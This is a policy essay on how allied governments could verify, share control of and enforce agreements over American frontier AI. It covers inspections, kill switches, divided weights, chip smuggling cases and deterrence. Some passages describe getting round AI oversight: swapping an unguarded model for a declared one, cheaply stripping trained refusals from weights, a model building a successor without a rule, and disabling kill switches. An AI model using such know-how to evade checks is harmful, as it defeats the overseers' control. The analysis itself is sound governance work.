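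Accounting for uranium works because nobody can copy it. If 25 kilograms are missing from a store, they must be somewhere else. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them and leave the original in place, so even perfect accounts of the original can't show whether copies exist. An hour of a chip's time is the closest equivalent in AI to a kilogram of uranium, since an hour used for one job can't be used for another. Inspectors can check whether all the chip-hours are accounted for, although the missing amount they need to detect is very small.

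The other big difference is that a lab can swap models much faster than an operator can alter an enrichment plant. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the agency that operators of enrichment plants such as Urenco's would let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of an unannounced request. Two hours gave operators time to cover secret equipment, but not to remove the pipework needed to make bomb-grade uranium. A lab could replace an unguarded model with the declared one in minutes, so AI inspectors need a continuous signed record far more than the right to arrive unannounced.

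The agency's methods for protecting secrets would transfer better. Its staff must keep what they learn confidential, and a government can reject a particular inspector. Under the stricter agreements that many states have signed, a site can cover sensitive equipment or turn off computer screens during a visit, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began to develop instruments that could check plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing the design of the weapons. The measurements stayed inside a closed system, and inspectors saw only a green or red light. The work produced prototypes, but the two governments never put the scheme into operation. Confidential computing could allow similar checks on AI models. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes it, one party supplies a model and the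 other a set of test questions, both review the program that combines them, and both learn only the result.

A green light is easier to define for plutonium, though, because physicists can agree on a minimum mass. The parties to an AI agreement would first have to agree which answers are harmful and how many of them a model may give before it fails the test.

### Inspecting a military model

Labs have business reasons to resist inspection. They fear that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, and the information that matters for judging a risk is often commercially valuable. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion in October included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*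 reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

Foreign inspectors would add to these fears, since some would come from countries with their own AI companies. The inspectors would also learn how to defeat the guardrails. A working jailbreak is dangerous no matter who has it, so inspectors should report it to the lab first and publish the details only after the lab has fixed the problem, as security researchers usually do with software flaws.

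Military secrecy is a much harder obstacle. The questions an intelligence agency asks a model could reveal the agency's targets, its methods and what it doesn't know. Agencies often run software on classified networks with no internet connection, so even the lab may be unable to see their sessions with the model. No government is likely to let foreigners read 300 randomly chosen sessions.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together. The United States could bring a sealed copy of its military model there, and the allies could run their own tests on it. But the allies would still need attestations from the classified servers to establish that this was the copy in use. The model on those servers may have fewer guardrails than the copy they tested.

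An automatic checker on those servers could examine every session without sending any text out, and report once a month only whether the model had broken an agreed rule. The Pentagon would worry that the checker was a spying device, and the allies would worry that the Pentagon had disabled it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for hardware that could verify such claims between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

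Scher and Thiergart consider instead training the model itself to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for systems like those of 2024 after a few years of research, but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. The allies would still need to know that nobody had retrained the model, as with the refusal that Davidson's essay proposes.

Nuclear agreements mostly exempt military programmes from inspection. The United States lets the IAEA inspect civilian sites but excludes sites of direct national security significance. A country without nuclear weapons may take uranium out of inspection to fuel a submarine, but it must agree on arrangements with the agency and tell it how much. Australia is negotiating the first such arrangement for the submarines it plans to buy from the United States and build with Britain.

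An AI agreement could copy the submarine rule. The US government would declare how many AI chips its military and intelligence agencies use, without saying what they use them for, and inspectors would confirm that all other chips run models with guardrails. Limiting the number of declared chips would make it harder to use AI to surveil an ally's entire population, because that takes a great deal of compute. The limit would do little to prevent a single cyberattack, which might need only 16 chips.

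## Holding the parties to the agreement

When inspectors find a breach, the other parties have to penalise whoever committed it. This is hardest when the United States is responsible. The labs and most of the data centres are there, so Washington could break an agreement by giving orders to companies it already regulates. The allies would have to respond with what they control, mainly chip supplies, and the United States may need those less as its AI improves.

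A simple condition captures the problem. The agreement holds while:

chance that the allies retaliate × the host's loss if they do > the host's gain from breaking the agreement

In an invented example, if the United States breaks the agreement, the allies have a 0.5 chance of retaliating, which would make it lose 60 units. Its expected loss is 30, which deters it from breaking the agreement for a gain of 10 or 20, but not for a gain of 40. To deter it when the gain is 40, the allies would need a chance of retaliating above two-thirds, or a way to inflict a loss above 80. If the gain is more than 60, even certain retaliation wouldn't be enough unless the allies could also inflict a larger loss.

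Better AI could make all three numbers worse for the allies. Sole control of a very capable system is worth more than sole control of today's models, so the gain rises. The loss falls if AI helps the United States build its own chip industry. If it fell to 30, the same allies could still deter a gain of 10 but no longer one of 20. The allies may also become more afraid to retaliate.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the power shift problem. The paper is about how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it won't use AI to destroy them, but much of its reasoning applies to allies too. In its formal model, an aggressive state that breaks its promise always suffers the penalty, so it keeps the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the prize. The condition above also accounts for the chance that nobody imposes the penalty.

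They also describe the problem of governments changing, which they call "type shift". The United States agreed to the nuclear deal with Iran under one president in 2015 and left it under the next in 2018. Money spent in advance also proves little about intentions, because an aggressive government would spend it too, having even more to gain from being trusted. The allies couldn't tell from a large American contribution to a joint lab whether the United States would keep its word once the lab succeeded. They would learn more from a deposit that the United States would lose only if it broke the agreement.

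The allies can't rely on a vote to impose the penalty. Enforcement under MacAskill's draft treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52 per cent, so it could block its own punishment. His other safeguards therefore have to work without a vote.

### Kill switches

MacAskill's Forethought plan would put kill switches in the joint project's data centres and give the leaders of all nine founding states access to the switches. Davidson's Forethought essay proposes kill switches on US data centres more generally, to protect his proposed exchange of chips for access to frontier AI.

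Davidson credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants something similar for a deal between the United States and China. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had built since the deal began. Allies could usefully copy that limit, so that they would threaten what the United States had gained through cooperation but not the older machines that its hospitals and banks use.

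MacAskill doesn't specify whether one founder could use the switch alone, and a lot depends on it. Imagine that each of the eight allies has a 2 per cent chance per year of using the switch wrongly, because of a mistake, a reckless leader or a stolen key. Each also has a 70 per cent chance of being willing to use it after a real American breach. If they decide independently, the chances are:

| Allies who must act together | Wrongful shutdown in a given year | Response to a real breach |
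|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | almost certain |
| 2 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 99% |
| 6 | almost zero | 55% |

If the allies decided independently, requiring two or three of them to agree would look much better than requiring one or six. But they would all face the same American threats at the same time, and if they all gave in, it wouldn't matter how many had to agree.

The United States would also have physical control of the buildings. Before cutting anyone off, a careful US government would disconnect the switches or move its work to data centres without them. The allies would therefore have to treat tampering with a switch as a breach in itself, and respond while they still could. The type of switch also matters, because engineers can restore a power supply in hours or days but can't repair chips whose internal fuses have blown.

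Patell and Guest consider automatic punishment, which would make retaliation almost certain. In the invented example, the expected loss of nearly 60 would then deter a party from breaking the agreement to gain 40. They cite the Iran deal as a partial precedent. If a party to that deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no member could veto the punishment. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

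An automatic switch could respond to something as simple as allied users getting no answers from a model. But a switch set to destroy chips after 72 hours without service would have gone off in June 2026 over an order that Washington lifted in less than three weeks. It would be safer to slow the chips first and destroy them only after months of failed negotiation. Patell and Guest also warn that someone could forge the evidence that sets off the switch.

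### Divided weights and scattered data centres

If it proves technically feasible, MacAskill would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that decrypting them would require the consent of at least six.

The usual way to do this is to divide the key rather than the weights, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points determine a straight line. If each founder holds one point on a line, and the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, any two founders can work out the key, but one alone learns nothing about it. With a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine, any six founders can recover the key, but any five learn nothing.

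The United States would then need five allies to open the weights. But six allies with a copy of the encrypted file could also open them without the United States, so Washington would probably insist that its own part always be necessary.

This protects the weights in storage, but chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Once the founders had agreed to use a model, the machines in American data centres would hold a complete copy in memory, and whoever controlled the buildings could try to extract it. Sealed devices such as flexHEGs would make that harder. Dividing the weights also wouldn't stop the United States from training a new model with its existing engineers and data centres, though it would give the allies some time, perhaps months.

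Spreading the data centres across member states lets the allies hold some of them as security. If Washington seized the half of the project's computing capacity in the United States, the other founders could shut Americans out of the rest. Patell and Guest suggest a similar arrangement for reassuring adversaries, in which the United States keeps some of its chips in a country over which it has little control and uses them remotely. Because the United States can still use the chips, they can stay abroad indefinitely, whereas a deposit of money would eventually have to be returned, and the United States could then break its promise without losing the deposit.

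The deposit would have to grow as America's compute grows, though. If allies hold 50 of America's 100 units of compute and the United States then builds another 100 at home, the allies could seize a quarter of its compute instead of half. A rule that a fixed share of new American chips must go abroad would solve this.

A more serious weakness is that the United States might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the country holding the chips could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the United States would have to overpower both its victim and that country at once. But Japan, Germany and South Korea all host large American forces, which makes them poor places to keep chips out of American reach.

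### Withholding chips and machines

A single government can cut off supplies without anyone else's consent. The Netherlands could refuse export licences for lithography machines, or South Korea could withhold memory chips, but either move would affect the United States only slowly.

ASML also maintains its machines, and ending maintenance would hurt sooner than ending sales. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also remotely disable its most advanced machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Using that power against the United States would stop the production of leading chips for everyone, including the allies, and severely damage Taiwan, so Washington could reasonably doubt that the Dutch would ever do it.

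MacAskill also suggests that allies could threaten to forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products, or start their own project, an "Airbus for AGI". They could also threaten to buy as many chips as possible and refuse to use them except in a joint project. Closing a market costs the labs money almost immediately, but it is a weak response if Washington cuts allies off, because Washington has then already decided to give up those customers. To deter a cutoff, the threat would have to cover other products too.

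He argues that these threats may not need to be very credible, because his plan requires little of the United States, which would still control most decisions. The less Washington gives up under an agreement, the less it gains by breaking it. But the allies then have to accept less of what they wanted in exchange for an agreement that is easier to enforce.

### Turning to China

Davidson argues that none of this leverage works unless the allies can get frontier AI from another country. If they stopped sending chips to the United States, they would lose access to its models and the income from the chips, and China is the only other country with frontier AI. If the United States refused them access and China offered it, he sees no reason for the allies to keep supplying the United States with chips or supporting it diplomatically and militarily. He therefore thinks they should be willing to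 sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He concedes that politicians wouldn't consider this today, but thinks they may once they understand what advanced AI means for national security.

A believable threat of this kind would improve two terms of the condition. The United States would lose more, because what it lost would go to its main rival, and the allies would be more willing to retaliate if they expected to still have some access afterward. China would have good reason to accept, since it makes few advanced AI chips and can't buy ASML's best machines.

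But allies that switched to China would depend on another government that could cut them off, and those with the most to offer are the least able to switch. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence, and Washington could interrupt production at the Dutch firm ASML, which builds its light sources in California. The threat to switch also suits only the worst breaches, because carrying it out is hard to undo. If the Netherlands responded to a cutoff by sending China its best lithography machines and Washington restored access a week later, the machines could not be recovered.

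An ally could face export restrictions just for preparing to switch. Washington already requires licences for exports to countries where it sees a high risk of diversion to China, and it might well extend that requirement to an ally that was openly building ties with Chinese AI companies.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, rejects the strategy's premise that middle powers can substantially influence frontier development in the United States and China. He thinks this idea was always contentious and is now "untenable". He also thinks AI safety advocates who pursue it damage their credibility in the middle powers and undermine how Americans see their work. He wants them to focus on making the use of AI go well in the middle powers. He may underrate how much the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but that dependence helps the allies only if they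 are prepared to use it as leverage.

A milder option is to keep Chinese models with public weights ready on allied chips. Neither Washington nor Beijing could withdraw a model that an ally had already downloaded. This would make a cut-off less painful without punishing the United States, and an ally that could manage without American models for a few months would be more likely to retaliate. It also wouldn't require sending China anything.

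### AI that refuses to attack other states

Davidson proposes a fallback in case the allies lose their leverage. They would first demand a pause in AI development, though he thinks the United States might refuse, and a pause would only delay superintelligence. They would also demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to help the United States crush other states.

In his optimistic case, the United States would give up little. It could still become as rich as it liked and protect itself, and other countries would cooperate with it instead of threatening its data centres. He also suggests training the AI to guarantee middle powers equal access to frontier models. This would help protect their economies, which a promise not to attack them would not do. An AI trained only to refuse to attack other states would have had no reason to object to the June order.

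He acknowledges that such a promise would be hard to make binding. Americans would have to give the AI military and political power permanently, so that the United States couldn't get around it even by passing new laws, and he admits this might seem insane to them. He expects the handover to be gradual, with no clear point at which humans could no longer take back control. If so, the allies would never know when the promise had become binding.

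Patell and Guest consider a weaker version that a government could adopt now. It would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specs, publish the procedure for changing them, and audit any use of versions without the rule. This would make a breach more visible and more embarrassing. They list several reasons why it couldn't guarantee anything:

- People who hold a model's weights can cheaply remove refusals that its developers trained into it.
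- A model that won't plan an attack may still do scientific research that leads to a weapon, and forbidding all such research would also block much that is useful.
- A model could help build a successor that lacks the rule.

A developer could try to make each model refuse to build a successor that lacks the rule. But this would make mistakes in the rule very hard to correct, and someone could use the same technique to entrench a much worse rule.

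### When an ally breaks the agreement

Allies can also cheat by passing chips to third countries, training models in secret or leaking weights. The same condition applies to them, and it is usually easier to satisfy because the United States can cut off an ally's access in a day. It is harder to find a breach and decide whether the ally's government was responsible.

#### Diverted chips

In October 2026, American prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company near Los Angeles, with sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100s. A packing list showed that they went to Kuala Lumpur, but prosecutors say that one of Lui's partners soon told a Malaysian official by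 email that all 27 had gone on to China. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s if each server held the usual eight, though some of Lui's chips were older A100s.

Other cases are larger or involve newer chips. In March, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and he pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes seemingly legitimate companies and relabelled goods. These are allegations, but they suggest that paperwork alone is poor evidence of a chip's location.

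Chips also leak through the host country, so an agreement that checked only the allies' chips would miss these routes. Lui's company was in California, and a CBS investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). In November, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that they were smuggling. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

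Singapore's experience shows why the agreement should distinguish a government from the companies on its territory. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024. Singaporean officers joined them in inspecting its site in June 2025. The US government has announced no charges against the company, but in November 2026 it put Singapore on the licence list. If an ally gets the same treatment whether it helps investigators or obstructs them, it has little reason to help. An independent panel should also decide who was at fault, because Washington could otherwise use an accusation of smuggling as an excuse to break its own promises.

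#### Secret training runs

Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 taxonomy divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect existing proposals to be technically sufficient for the first two tasks. In the worst case, the authorities could cut the power to a monitored site or halt chip production.

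Hidden chips are a much harder problem. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. An owner may even be able to hide a site large enough for satellites to detect normally. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

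At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach the limit of 10^27 operations in MacAskill's treaty, while 100,000 would take less than ten months. To exceed the limit secretly, an ally would therefore probably need one of the largest sites that could still escape detection. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so the limit would have to fall over time, and smaller hidden sites would start to matter.

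Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover what should happen after someone finds a violation. It would make sense to suspend an ally's chip deliveries first, then its model updates, and to expel it only as a last resort, because an expelled ally would keep its chips and no longer have any reason to admit inspectors.

#### Leaked weights

No penalty can recover leaked weights, and the threat of one does little to prevent a leak through carelessness or espionage. If a lab gave each ally a slightly different copy of the model, it might be able to tell whose copy had leaked. It could then withhold its next model from the ally whose copy leaked until that ally had improved its security. However, a thief could try to hide the differences by retraining the model.

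### Deterrence and escalation

The idea that countries could keep the peace by threatening one another's data centres also appears in work on rivalry between great powers. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's forecast that great powers would use cyberattacks or even missiles to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

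Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side can strike back after being hit, for example with missiles on submarines, because neither then gains much by striking first. Kill switches might not offer this stability. If Washington believed it could disconnect every switch in one night, it would be tempted to do so in a crisis. The allies would know this and be tempted to use the switches first. During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides that both prefer peace may attack because each fears that the other is about to.

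Slower switches reduce the danger. For example, American chips could need a new licence from the allies every 90 days. If the allies refused to renew it, both sides would have up to three months to negotiate before the chips stopped. But the United States could also use that time to replace the chips or finish training a decisive model, so slow switches would work better in ordinary disputes than in a race to superintelligence.

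Outsiders might exploit the switches too. Patell and Guest note that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, may already have something like a kill switch in American infrastructure. China would have reason to steal the allies' keys, or to fake an American breach so that the allies shut down the data centres themselves. Davidson mentions that America could also reassure allies by placing its data centres where they would be easy to attack, perhaps in space, but enemies could then attack them more easily too.

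Military threats would be more dangerous. MacAskill writes that if the United States built AGI alone, some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war. Davidson wants middle powers to maintain nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, as leverage rather than for use. It is hard to imagine Britain threatening the United States in this way, partly because its nuclear missiles come from a stock that the United States maintains.

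Smaller penalties would be safer and, for most breaches, probably more effective. On the invented scale, the United States might gain 10 by cutting off one ally for three weeks. A 90 per cent chance of losing 15 would deter that, and the allies could impose that loss by temporarily slowing the American chips they host. But small penalties wouldn't deter a breach worth 40 to the United States, so the allies would still depend on threats they might not dare to carry out for the breaches they fear most.

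## Why Washington, the companies and the allies might refuse

The US government would give up more than any other party to a shared-control agreement, and its leaders show little interest in sharing. President Trump said on 29 September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence" as his administration's new name for AI.

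### What the administration wants

Trump was speaking at the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promise to control their models' dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. Allied governments have no part in any of these steps. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also creates no common auditor and prescribes no method of testing.

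The administration resists binding rules even at home. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", meaning no agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But officials who feared cyberattacks intervened twice in the summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they privately admit that they can't leave the industry completely alone. They seem to prefer to decide case by case, and a treaty with voting rules would take away that freedom.

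Washington apparently gave little weight to allies in the most important of those decisions, the June order. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the order was about domestic cybersecurity and that nobody in Washington seriously considered its effects on allies. This is an outsider's reading, but it fits the 24 hours of hurried talks before the order. When officials did consider allies, as in the March draft of the chip export rule, they asked them for investment. Allies can therefore expect Washington to offer them a deal before it offers them a vote on its decisions.

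The administration has been more willing to talk to China. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauds in his November essay. The two governments also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Britain and Japan would not take part in a bilateral dialogue, so the two governments with frontier labs could agree on limits on AI that the allies would have to accept.

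### Would joining serve American interests?

MacAskill argues in his plan for Forethought that the United States would benefit from sharing control, because it would still largely control a monopoly on AGI while sharing the cost with other countries, recruiting more of the best researchers and securing its supply of chips. But the United States could get most of these benefits while giving up less.

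He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders a combined $150 billion. The American government would pay much less than if it funded the project alone. But private investors now fund American frontier AI, and some of them are foreigners who get no say in how the government treats the labs. Joining would therefore cost American taxpayers half a trillion dollars more than the current arrangement.

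The argument about talent is stronger. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. MacAskill thinks foreign researchers may become reluctant to help build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. The June order gave them a more immediate reason to worry by barring Anthropic's own foreign staff from the models. A project founded by nine countries would presumably give researchers from all nine access. But Washington could also reassure foreign researchers without a treaty, by adding a paragraph to such orders that exempts vetted employees.

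MacAskill hopes that members would give the project priority for the newest chips and persuade ASML and TSMC to expand. American buyers are already near the front of the queue, so expansion would be worth more to them than priority. But a long-term purchase commitment could encourage the companies to expand without giving the Dutch or the Japanese a vote. The treaty's main advantage is that it would insure against a future quarrel with those countries, and the administration doesn't act as if it fears one.

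MacAskill also thinks the United States would benefit from checks on any single actor's power. Many Americans might agree, but the president would have to negotiate limits on his own power.

Washington's decision depends heavily on how important American leaders expect AI to be. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, MacAskill expects cost-sharing to weigh more heavily. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement enormously, he thinks they would pay far more and take allied threats more seriously. He considers a deal more likely if they expect an explosion, but thinks they are less likely to expect one. The same belief could also lead Washington to refuse, because an intelligence explosion would make sole control more valuable. MacAskill answers that the plan leaves most decisions to the Americans. However, a president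 who thought he was in a race would probably care most about deploying models, which the allies could block.

### What Congress would have to approve

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can stop it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so the agreement would need support from both.

The president could instead ask both houses to approve it by ordinary majorities, as presidents have done with trade agreements. He could also sign it on his own authority, but his successor could then drop it just as easily, and he couldn't commit hundreds of billions of dollars without Congress. For Intelsat, Congress passed the law that created COMSAT, and the government later signed the interim agreements without sending them to the Senate as a treaty. A joint AI project could start the same way, with a law that authorised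 the money and set limits on what the president could sign.

Congress would also have to limit the powers the administration used in June. Otherwise the Commerce Department could cut off a member under the export control law while the treaty was still in force. A withdrawal clause matters too, because presidents have left several treaties without asking the Senate. In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. Allies could ask for the same protection, although no court has ruled whether such a law binds the president.

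### What the lab chiefs propose

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for governing frontier AI. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and they want the United States to lead. They differ mainly on how much power Washington should have (Constantin 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei calls for a federal agency, similar to the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release. He also calls for a coalition of democracies that would "freely share chips" and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would defend one another against hostile AI and reject the use of AI for repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs.

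Sam Altman proposed an international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) says it would include government representatives, technical experts and others, set standards, and make the technology available to countries that follow the rules. Altman wrote that it could be "a governance mechanism over the labs", and of the three, his proposal comes closest to giving foreign governments a say in what the labs do. But he envisages American leadership, and a seat in the forum wouldn't by itself let a foreign government veto a lab's decisions.

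Demis Hassabis gives the most detailed plan for testing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under government supervision. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis hopes that other countries will build on this work to create shared standards, but he gives their governments no seats on the body.

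| Plan | Votes in a lab | Chips for allies | Inspection by allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | None | Free trade within the coalition, but no fixed share | None, though regulators would coordinate their rules |
| Altman | None, but governments would be represented in a standards forum | None | None, though the forum would analyse risks |
| Hassabis | None | None | None, because an American body would run the tests |

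Amodei's offer on chips would remove the risk that a British buyer suddenly needs a licence, but the buyer would still have to outbid Microsoft. And since each country would keep full authority, the United States could presumably still issue an order like the one in June. TechCentral makes a similar objection to the Hassabis plan, which would make Washington's decisions more predictable but leave its export control powers intact.

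Other companies offer foreign governments no more than this. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google wants developers to certify their own models to a new federal body. Meta rejects review before release and discusses cooperation only between the labs and the US government. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presents American state and federal rules as the groundwork for a US-led global framework.

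The companies have reasons to prefer standards to shared ownership. Under MacAskill's plan, a lab would become a contractor that didn't own the models it trained, and labs without a contract could train frontier models only with the project's approval. A lab's researchers might be drawn to the chance of much larger training runs, but its shareholders expect to own what it builds.

Nvidia would probably dislike a rule that reserved chips for allies, as it disliked the bill that would have reserved them for Americans. It would have much less reason to object if the allies promised to buy the chips at the market price, since that would give it more customers and make it less dependent on a few large American buyers.

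Some critics doubt that the companies' standards would restrain even the companies themselves. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, who says that if compliance is voluntary, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He points out that international standards on banking and money laundering worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the companies' offer on condition that governments and civil society help write the standards. That would give allies some influence without a share in any lab, and Washington might find it much easier to accept.

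### Why the allies might not hold together

MacAskill proposes that a small group of democracies agree on terms before approaching the United States together. But the members would contribute different things, from Dutch lithography machines to Australian land and energy. Countries with essential factories could reasonably ask for more than an equal share of the founders' 15 per cent, and New Zealand would have trouble justifying as large a share as Japan's.

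Washington can also make each ally a separate offer. In a hypothetical example, each of eight allies gains 10 if they all hold out for a common deal, 6 if it makes its own deal with Washington, and 2 if it holds out and another ally doesn't. Each thinks every other ally has a 90 per cent chance of holding out. The chance that all seven others do so is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, so holding out is worth about 5.8 on average, slightly less than the 6 from a separate deal. Each ally therefore takes the separate deal, although all eight would have done better together. With only three allies, holding out is worth 8.5, so a few countries with essential factories would have a better chance of staying united.

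Those countries are also among the most exposed to American pressure. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea and Britain would reliably join a rival AI project, because they need American security guarantees. He imagines the United States offering Britain data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and asks whether Britain would refuse. His argument concerns a lab built without the Americans, but allies bargaining as a bloc for a place in an American lab would face similar offers. He suggests that members commit most of their money and other resources at the start, with no way to take them back if they leave.

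European law would complicate MacAskill's plan further. The plan would require its members to cut off AI-related trade with countries that train large models without permission. Germany and the Netherlands can't do that alone, because the EU runs their trade policy. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 governments, so France, which MacAskill doesn't include as a founder, could block them.

### Taiwan

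MacAskill would deny Taiwan founder status to attract China, even though the project needs Taiwan's factories more than any other country's. He wants TSMC to expand its production, to serve Nvidia first, and perhaps to make its most advanced chips only for the project. Taiwan could buy shares and vote them, but the nine founders would hold the kill switches and the pieces of the encrypted weights, and only they would count towards the founders' veto.

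Taiwan would have good reason to refuse those terms. Other countries have a reason to protect Taiwan because it is important to the chip supply, and an agreement that gave nine other governments control of the chips could weaken that reason. Taiwan might accept in return for a stronger American security promise, but such a promise would make China less likely to join, which would defeat the purpose of the exclusion.

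Excluding Taiwan may not be necessary. Taiwan was a founding member of the Asian Development Bank in 1966. When China joined twenty years later, Taiwan stayed in, although the bank renamed it "Taipei,China" over its protests. An AI project could also start with Taiwan as a founder and negotiate about the name later. China would have less to gain from joining an AI project with an American majority than it had from joining a development bank, so it might well stay out whatever Taiwan's status.

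### China and the countries left outside

China would have to stop its own frontier training, or get permission for it, in return for a minority stake. It could buy at most the 23 per cent that MacAskill sets aside for later members, while the United States would hold 52 per cent. If it refused and kept training large models, members would cut it off from AI-related trade. Beijing would probably see this as an ultimatum. Chinese state media have already objected to the much looser coalition that Amodei proposed in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times' accusation that Amodei's plan was meant to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

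The accusation has some basis. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and to make sure that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States, as The Indian Express notes, though he also proposes that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. China is unlikely to accept a joint slowdown that preserves the American lead. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) also describes China's ambition to build its own AI governance institutions, which would give it an alternative.

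Countries outside both camps would get little from MacAskill's project. He concedes that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. India has more than a sixth of the world's people but would receive about 1 per cent of the equity under his formula for countries in good standing. TechCentral complains that the Hassabis plan gives no African government a say in which models reach its market. These countries could turn to Chinese developers such as Zhipu, which publishes the weights of its latest model and doesn't require governments to sign a treaty.

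### A lab without the Americans

Some writers want middle powers to build their own frontier lab instead. In their blueprint, Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, propose a partnership of "bridge powers" that would pool their computers, data and researchers, and own the models together. They compare this with importing closed models, adopting open ones and supporting national companies, and conclude that only the partnership can reach the frontier and protect sovereignty at a bearable cost. They also suggest that the partnership could specialise in reliable AI for industries that hesitate to use today's models.

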